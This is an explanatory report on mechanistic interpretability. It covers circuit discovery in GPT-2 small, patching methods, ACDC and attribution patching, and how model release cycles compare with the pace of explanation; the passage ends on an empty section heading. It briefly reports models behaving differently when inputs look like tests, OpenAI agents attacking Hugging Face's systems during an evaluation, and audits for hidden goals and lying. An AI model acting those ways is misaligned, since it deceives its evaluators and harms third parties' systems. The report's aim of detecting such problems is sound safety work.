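# How long it takes to explain a language model's internal mechanisms, and how far they let us predict its behaviour

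## What counts as explaining a model, and what counts as predicting it

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. A chat assistant writes its replies by repeating this step. Developers choose how the program learns, but they do not write the rules it follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but it does not label what each number does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out from those numbers what its parts compute.

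Much of the interest in explaining models comes from concern about safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the hope that a developer who knows how a model computes its answers can evaluate, predict and control it better than one who has only the answers. The survey also points out that researchers have mostly assumed this rather than tested it.

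Explaining a model's internal mechanisms is slow, and developers replace their models often. Anyone who has to explain a model before a release therefore needs to know how long the explanation will take and what it will let them predict. Both answers depend heavily on what "explain" and "predict" mean.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million adjustable numbers. That is tiny by present standards, which is partly why so much detailed work uses it. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", as a human reader would.

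The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here there are thirteen words and a comma. Each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of twelve layers. A layer does not overwrite a list. It computes something and adds the result on. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

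where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list before layer $\ell$ and the other two terms are what the layer's two components add to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one component put in. After the last layer the model turns the list at the final token, "to", into a probability for each possible next token.

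The attention component consists of attention heads, twelve per layer in this model, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on that token and each earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion. At the second "John", some heads draw mostly on the first "John" and so add a signal that the name is a repeat. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which combines the numbers in the token's list into a single output. These outputs are called activations, as are the lists themselves and anything else the model computes along the way. Activations change with every sentence, while the weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same.

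Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This may happen because the model overlaps more concepts than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that each represent one concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should be active when its concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the associated behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more likely to refuse requests when they add it, and less likely when they remove it. According to the survey, this may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

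A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that produces one behaviour. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found the best-known one, which completes the sentence above. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarises its steps: it finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. One group of heads detects that "John" is repeated. A second group, at the final token, turns attention away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

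Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means switching a part off, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. A part was necessary if ablating it impairs the behaviour, and the circuit was sufficient if the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside it.

### Three sizes of explanation

The narrowest explanation covers a single answer, such as why a particular prompt led to "Mary". The result is a diagram or a list of parts that holds for that prompt only, so the next prompt needs a new one. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas a chat assistant's reply may run to hundreds, and nobody yet has a good way to summarise the computation behind all of them.

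An explanation of one behaviour covers many inputs. Here the claim is about name-finding in general, and the researcher has to say what "in general" means by assembling a dataset of example prompts. The usual procedure scores each connection on each prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the top connections as the circuit. Its quality measure is faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

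In this formula, $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means it does no better than $\varnothing$.

A circuit found on one version of a task may not carry over to another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, using GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion weights. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits carried over in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.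 One task gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit built on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

They also mixed addition problems and box questions in one dataset. The standard procedure returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions, though the circuit for each separate task hardly worked on the other task. A good score therefore doesn't establish whether the researcher has found one mechanism or combined two. Until someone has checked how many mechanisms a behaviour contains, a time quoted "per behaviour" is a lower limit for planning.

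The largest explanation covers the whole model, in enough detail to answer any question about it. Some researchers argue for aiming at this however much work it takes, while others settle for partial knowledge that helps with a particular safety task. No one has completed such an explanation for a language model of practical size, so we have no example of how long one takes. Even for a single behaviour, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for only 60–80% of the variation.

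### Four kinds of prediction

In rising order of difficulty, as a rule, an explanation might let someone predict:

1. the effect of an intervention inside the model
2. the output on new inputs similar to those already studied
3. behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs
4. an upper limit on how often a rare failure occurs

Predicting an intervention means saying in advance how an ablation, or some other change to the activations, will affect the output. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers often judge explanations this way. This is a real test, but it covers a situation that never arises in ordinary use, when nobody switches off attention heads.

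A similar new input might be the same sentence with different names and a different shop. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps by its "explanation utility", which is the share of outputs that people predict correctly with the explanation minus the share they predict correctly without it. The subtraction matters because people can often guess what a model will do on a familiar type of question.

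An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the inputs used to train the model or build the explanation. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. They chose training strings on which two rules always agreed: "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested brackets". For example, both rules accept `(())` and reject `)))`. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings, where the rules agree. The string `)(` is out-of-distribution because the counting rule accepts it and the nesting rule rejects it. On such strings, the models behaved differently despite their nearly identical test scores. Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few followed a cruder rule based on the first bracket.

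The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is less clear in ordinary language. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) cross it by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about whether a price falls within a range. Accuracy drops, and the task is to predict which answers are wrong.

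A limit on rare failures is a different sort of claim, because it covers inputs that nobody has looked at. If $n$ randomly drawn tests produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ (solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$). Three thousand clean tests put the rate under one in a thousand, which still allows up to a thousand failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. Getting to one in a million takes three million clean tests. These limits hold only if real use resembles the tests, and it won't when someone is deliberately searching for harmful inputs. An explanation of the mechanism could in principle do better by showing that a failure cannot happen, but present results are some way from that. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that the overlap between a model's circuits for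 different arithmetic formats correlates with its success across them, and states that this is statistical prediction. A formal guarantee would require knowing what procedure the shared parts carry out, not just that the model uses them.

### An explanation that passes one test and fails another

The name-finding circuit does well on interventions. Nainani and colleagues ablated everything outside it and tested it on the original type of prompt. They measured the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John". The difference was 3.484 for the full model and 3.119 for the circuit alone, so the circuit preserved about 90% of it.

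They then inserted "Mary was happy" after the word "store". Both names now occur twice, so a rule that drops repeated names has nothing left to output. If another sentence about Mary is added, her name is repeated most, so as they interpret the rule, it should drop "Mary" and output "John".

| Times "Mary" occurs | Answer by the three-step rule | Full model's preference for "Mary" | Circuit's preference for "Mary" | Circuit divided by model |
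|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Mary" | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | none | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | "John" | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small kept giving "Mary" the higher probability, by about 89% to 11% in the middle case. The three-step rule makes no prediction for that case and a wrong one for the last row.

The circuit also outperformed the full model by a factor of two and a half, which is odd for a part of that model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original prompts, only the second "John" fed the heads that detect repeats, so the test treated the paths to those heads from all other tokens as outside the circuit and ablated them. With the new prompts, the same procedure cuts off the second "Mary". The ablated model can then detect only that "John" is repeated, so it gets the right answer because of the ablation.

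The rule in words failed, but the list of parts held up much better. When the researchers searched for circuits again on the two new prompt types, they found all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. This is one behaviour in one very small model, so it shows that the two tests can give different results but is little evidence of how often they do.

An explanation can also predict how a model will treat new inputs without predicting what happens when its internals are changed. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked where nesting breaks down. Of the two- and three-layer models that had such a head on in-distribution strings, 96% favoured the nesting rule on the new strings. Yet when the researchers flattened the attention in models with one common variety of these heads, the models followed the rule more closely, so those heads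 had been hindering it. The ranking by difficulty is therefore a rule of thumb, and an explanation has to be tested on each kind of prediction separately.

### The baseline: testing outputs alone

Most of what we know about how a model will behave comes from running it and reading its output. Behavioural testing needs few resources and no access to the activations, and it covers thousands of cases in the time it takes to study one circuit. It has well-known weaknesses: test questions leak into training data, models reach right answers through shortcuts that later fail, and some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Even so, an explanation that takes weeks to produce and predicts no better than a day of testing improves our understanding of the model but not our ability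 to predict its behaviour.

Such comparisons are fairly recent, and the results are mixed. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers were correct, using either its confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) or the internal variables that earlier work had shown to drive the answer. The two did about equally well on familiar inputs, but on inputs that differed from these, the best method based on internals beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84% on a measure of how reliably it ranked right answers above wrong ones. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* likewise found that circuit measurements provided information beyond the model's uncertainty about its output.

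A simple baseline can predict a model's behaviour better than its internals do. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a bracket model would follow from its training settings alone, chiefly its number of layers and one regularisation parameter. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the settings scored 0.95 and the model's attention heads scored 0.85. The heads were the better predictor only for models trained with settings absent from the data, where they scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54.

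*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, opened in 2026, that extends this question to much stronger models. Entrants take an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still be right when the problem is altered. On an eight-billion-weight reasoning model, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) was right 58% of the time, and a classifier using signs of uncertainty in the written reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points respectively, are too wide to rank the two methods with confidence, and the probe is barely distinguishable from guessing.

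## How quickly models are replaced and how late their explanations arrive

The time available to explain a model depends on how soon another one replaces it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

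### What counts as a replacement

The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates these together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's score can therefore shift when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested it.

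Such shifts can change which model ranks first. In the edition used for the count of 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.00, just below the 161.29 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later table from Epoch AI, Fable 5 has 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71, which puts Fable 5 first.

Many of the 17 changes are about this small. If a new model counts as the leader only when its 90% confidence interval lies wholly above the old leader's, the later table shows six changes of lead between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Each of the last five came 96 to 120 days after the previous one. (GPT-5 has no interval, because its score fixes the scale.) This test is strict, so a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, but a clearly better one appears about every three to four months.

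Replacement became faster in early 2024, and its pace has been roughly level since. Of the 16 completed leads after GPT-4's in the later table, the first eight have a median of 47.5 days and the last eight a median of 48. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible reasons for GPT-4's longer lead: the model was unusually far ahead of its rivals, and competition has since become fiercer.

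Someone explaining a particular model may care more about its successor than about a rival's release. By Epoch's dates, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4 after 75 days, and the next five versions of Opus after 111, 73, 70, 42 and 57 days. It has generally replaced Sonnet, its mid-sized model, more slowly. Each version from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6 lasted between 87 and 141 days, with no sign of the intervals getting shorter. Fable went from version 5 to version 5.2 in exactly five months, with one version in between.

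The number of products can differ from the number of models that need explaining. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), these two products run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Much of an explanation of one should therefore hold for the other. But when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about a high-risk subject, an older Opus model answers it, so explaining how Fable 5.2 handles such requests means explaining two models. Anthropic also continues to recommend Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although the newer models beat it on nearly every test the company ran. A model can therefore stay in wide use after newer ones outperform it, and an explanation of it remains useful as long as people use the model.

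### The lag between a model and its explanation

Three studies and one set of tools illustrate the delay. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name appeared as a preprint in November 2022 and was published at a conference in 2023. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and its *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at individual answers. Google DeepMind released the tools, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. They are the largest open set of their kind so far, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

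| Model | Released | Study or tools published | Lag in months | Months until the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | 45 | 15 (GPT-3) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 2024 | May 2024 | 3 | 4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 | 12 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | 13 (Gemma 4) |

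Epoch's dates for the two Claude models match the dates in their version numbers. The models became publicly available up to two weeks later, so measuring from public release would shorten those lags slightly.

Only the study of GPT-2 small came out after the next generation of its model. The other three appeared before their models' successors, though *Scaling Monosemanticity* did so by only a month. By this measure, explanations arrive less late than people usually complain, but the comparison favours the researchers because Anthropic and Google DeepMind studied small or mid-sized models, which their developers replace less often than the largest ones. Better models were already available when each study appeared. For example, Anthropic released the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month before it published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

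The index gives a rough idea of how far behind the studied models were. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, Claude 3 Sonnet was 9 points below the leader, GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about 15 points below OpenAI's o1 when its study came out. When it launched the index, Epoch estimated that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By Epoch's estimate, o1 could handle tasks about eight times as long as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

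Claude 3.5 Haiku was already 9 points behind the leader when it was released, so most of that 15-point gap did not come from slow research. The other 6 points built up over the five months before the study appeared. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so each further month of delay adds a little over one point to the gap. In this case, a team that wanted its explanations to apply to the strongest models would have gained more by choosing a stronger model than by publishing sooner.

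Anthropic's researchers have moved toward studying models closer to the frontier. Their recent studies include one on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one that applied natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, to Claude Opus 4.6. On release, Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points below the leading model and Opus 4.6 about 1 point below. But Opus 4.6 was also replaced sooner. Opus 4.7 followed it after 70 days, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed Sonnet 4.5 after 141, so researchers had ten weeks to publish a study of Opus 4.6 while it was still the newest Opus.

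### Why the lag is a poor estimate of working time

An explanation published five months after a model's release may have taken more or less than five months to produce. Researchers at the company that built the model can start before the public has it, and they may spend years developing a method on smaller models first. They may also finish the analysis long before they publish it. The 45 months for GPT-2 small include years in which nobody was working on that particular circuit. Someone planning a project needs to know the hours of work and the amount of computing required, which can't be worked out from release dates.

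Some research on a model's internals is now published with the model. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before release and reported the results in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, so the lag by the table's measure was zero. But Anthropic was investigating particular safety questions, not trying to explain how the model works in general.

The longer studies are partial too. Wang and colleagues explained how a model completes one kind of sentence, *Scaling Monosemanticity* took its features from a single layer, and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku covered a selection of prompts. Each date in the table therefore marks the first substantial explanation of some part of the model.

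The table also leaves out models that nobody has studied in such detail, and for those the lag is still growing. None of the table's four models ever led Epoch's index. Of the 17 models that took the lead in the later table, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. All three companies keep these models' weights private, so outside researchers can prompt them but cannot inspect activations or run ablations. An explanation of most leading models therefore depends on whether the developer assigns staff to the work and publishes what they find. Outsiders can work faster on open models such as Gemma 3, but when Gemma Scope 2 came out, the largest Gemma 3 model was at least 22 points behind the leader.

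### Whether the gap is growing

Release dates alone do not show whether explanations are falling behind. Leading models have changed at a steady rate, the published lags vary too much to show a trend, and Anthropic has moved on to studying models closer to the most capable ones. The better argument that explanations are falling behind is based on how much there is to explain in each model.

In November 2026, Mediasat reported that an Anthropic engineer had asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), which wrote, tested and reviewed code continuously for eight days. This is a favourable example from the model's own developer, but it shows how much output a single request can now produce, while most interpretability methods explain only one token of that output.

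Investigators have already had this problem with ordinary text. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios quotes outside investigators who had so much evidence to read that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". The evidence included the OpenAI agents' reasoning in plain English, which is far easier to read than activations.

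On 1 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, for example ones based on interpretability, to keep up. An alignment audit is a search for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Hubinger's remark suggests that existing techniques, including those that look inside the model, aren't enough. He gave no figures, such as how many hidden problems auditors now miss compared with a year earlier. His remark is also about audits as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether explanations of internals are taking longer to produce.

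### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a medical scan that could diagnose even very advanced systems, and he was ready to bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he worried that it might not have that long, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

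The 2027 goal could be met without a full explanation. A probe might detect that a model is lying without showing how it came to lie, and "most problems" allows for some misses. But the goal doesn't define which problems count, or how often a reliable method may miss one. In an exercise the essay describes, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Repeating this with many different flaws would give a detection rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

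Anthropic says that its techniques make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning", which is a more modest claim than its goal of reliable detection. Hubinger's remark, made 17 months after the essay, also suggests that the goal hasn't been reached, since an auditor who could reliably detect most problems would have less need of new techniques. Neither statement rules out success by the end of 2027, but whatever methods Anthropic has by then must work on models that don't exist yet. If it keeps replacing Opus about every ten weeks, the average of the six intervals above, it will release roughly six more versions between November 2026 and the end of 2027.

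## Finding the mechanism behind one behaviour

The name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small is a good example of what explaining a single behaviour involves. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's choice of "Mary" over "John" to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Other researchers have since tested faster methods by checking whether they find the same circuit, so any mistakes in it affect those tests too.

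### Choosing the sentences and the score

The researchers first had to turn one sentence into a dataset. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 first names and a short list of common words for places and objects. They used only single-token words, which kept matching words at matching positions.

The score was the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

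Each sentence also needs a partner that differs in the detail under study. One kind of partner swaps the names' roles in the second clause ("Mary gave a drink to"), so the right answer becomes "John". Another replaces the original names with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

An experiment that replaces a model's activations can detect only the information that differs between the original and the replacement. Every sentence in the original dataset contains a repeated name, so replacing a head's activation with its average over that dataset would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages from sentences with three different names.

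### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one part of the model contributes to the difference between two partners. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the partner ("corrupted") prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.

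The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a score. A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it brought back the whole clean score.

One of the experiments in Wang and colleagues supplies numbers for this. On ordinary sentences the score was 3.55. When the researchers replaced the outputs of four heads in the middle of the model with outputs from role-swapped sentences, the score fell to −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name. They patched corrupted activations into a clean run, but since the names are random, reversing the direction should only reverse the signs. The clean score is then 3.55, the corrupted score about −3.55 and the patched score 3.16:

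$$\frac{3.16 - (-3.55)}{3.55 - (-3.55)} = \frac{6.71}{7.10} \approx 0.95$$

So these four heads carry about 95% of the difference between the two sentences.

The same experiment showed that the heads pass on both which name repeats and where it first occurred. The score fell to −0.99 when the researchers reversed only the position, but was still 1.77 when they reversed only the name, so the model relies more on the position. The score is approximately $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ and $n$ are 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $n$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The formula's average error over the six combinations was 7% of the normal score, but the researchers derived it from those same six results and did not test it on new interventions.

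### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching cannot separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the replaced activation only along a chosen route and holds the other heads at their original values. Testing one head takes four runs of the model per pair of sentences. Two of those runs record activations that can be reused for every head, so testing all 144 heads against one destination takes about 290 runs per pair.

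The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Three attention heads in late layers strongly raised the model's preference for the right name, and two lowered it. The first three attended mostly to the right name. The researchers also tested whether these three heads would copy any name they attended to, and found that the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three Name Mover Heads, then looked for the heads that directed the Name Mover Heads' attention, and so on back towards the input.

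| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next one |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repeated name by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
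| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the probability of that name |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

The four heads in the worked example are the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). The explanation covers only attention heads. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The contribution of those MLPs remains unexplained.

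### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues defined three tests. In the formulas below, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without a set of heads $K$.

A faithful circuit performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56. This is usually reported as the circuit achieving 87% of the model's performance.

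Completeness requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to score similarly when we remove the same heads from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. If the circuit omits something the model uses, removing some $K$ should make the circuit fail while the model keeps working. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could check only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the sets that gave the largest gap, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

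Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit $C$ to matter. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ along with $K$ gives a very different score $F$ from removing $K$ alone, meaning that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head passed, but the threshold for a large change was low, at 1% of the original score.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict how the model would handle new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers correctly predicted that errors would increase,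 but they could not estimate from the circuit how often the model would fail. They also point out that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### Where the working time goes

Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours the project took. It needed little computing, since they describe about eight backward searches of the kind above, or about 2,300 runs of a very small model in total for each pair of sentences. Most of the effort must have gone into designing the sentences, reading attention patterns and devising a separate check for each class of head. They left out some planned checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time.

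*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several earlier projects shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a score. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons. They then patch repeatedly to remove the irrelevant parts, and work out what the remaining parts do. Usually they repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or level of detail.

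A researcher planning such a study can therefore easily estimate the number of model runs, but not the number of working days. The interpretation also has no clear stopping point, since a researcher can always ask what information an attention head carries or whether it behaves the same way on other sentences.

### The same approach on a model 500 times larger

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it finds the letter, A to D, that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice exam question, but not how it determines which answer is right. The full model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with seven billion weights did so 26% of the time, about what guessing would give.

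Finding the final parts of the circuit took fairly little compute. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can measure how much every head and MLP adds directly to the score for each letter in one run, if we treat the model's final rescaling as fixed. Over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the questions.

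The harder part was explaining what those components do. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends to the right answer's letter and copies it to the output. These heads choose a letter using signals that the researchers could reduce to three dimensions without hurting performance on the exam questions. The researchers guessed that the signals meant "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work the same way however the items are labelled.

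| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The simplified heads recovered about a third to a half of the effect |
| Numbers as labels | The model itself did poorly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The explanation therefore held for changes in layout but only partly for changes in labels. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the signals combine general information about list position with information specific to the letters A to D. They expected this distinction to matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, for which their description gives no reliable prediction. They also left most of the circuit's earlier parts unidentified.

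The team calls this kind of manual work "very labor intensive" but again doesn't say how many hours it took. One member also had to redesign the software extensively before it could handle such a large model. A team with working tools would save that time on its next project but would still have to interpret the heads.

### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the repeated patching with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts at the output and works backwards, testing each edge in turn:

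1. Replace the activation that travels along the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and human researchers had already identified all 68. It also found all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had described.

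ACDC's results are sensitive to its settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human circuit and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.87 on name-finding with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the war sentences, it scored 0.85 with the KL divergence and 0.46 with that task's own metric. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. It found the Negative Name Mover Heads only at very low thresholds with the KL divergence, and not at all with the logit difference. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because the human circuits may contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

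### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with an estimate. During training, developers use a backward pass to compute gradients, which show how much a score would change for a tiny change in each number inside the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same calculation to score edges:

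$$\text{estimated effect} = (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $e$ is the activation on an edge and $L$ is the score, such as the logit difference. If an activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The method estimates the effect of every edge from one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

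A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. The table assumes one run over the whole set of prompts takes a second. The last column uses the same edge-counting method for a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, as in Chinchilla.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32,000 | about 40 million |
| Runs for ACDC | about 32,000 | about 40 million |
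| Time for ACDC | 9 hours | 460 days |
| Runs for attribution patching | 2, plus 1 backward pass | 2, plus 1 backward pass |
| Time for attribution patching | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

A run of the larger model would take much longer than a run of GPT-2 small, so both times in the last column are too low. ACDC's published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. This growth still makes ACDC impractical for the largest models.

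### When the estimate fails

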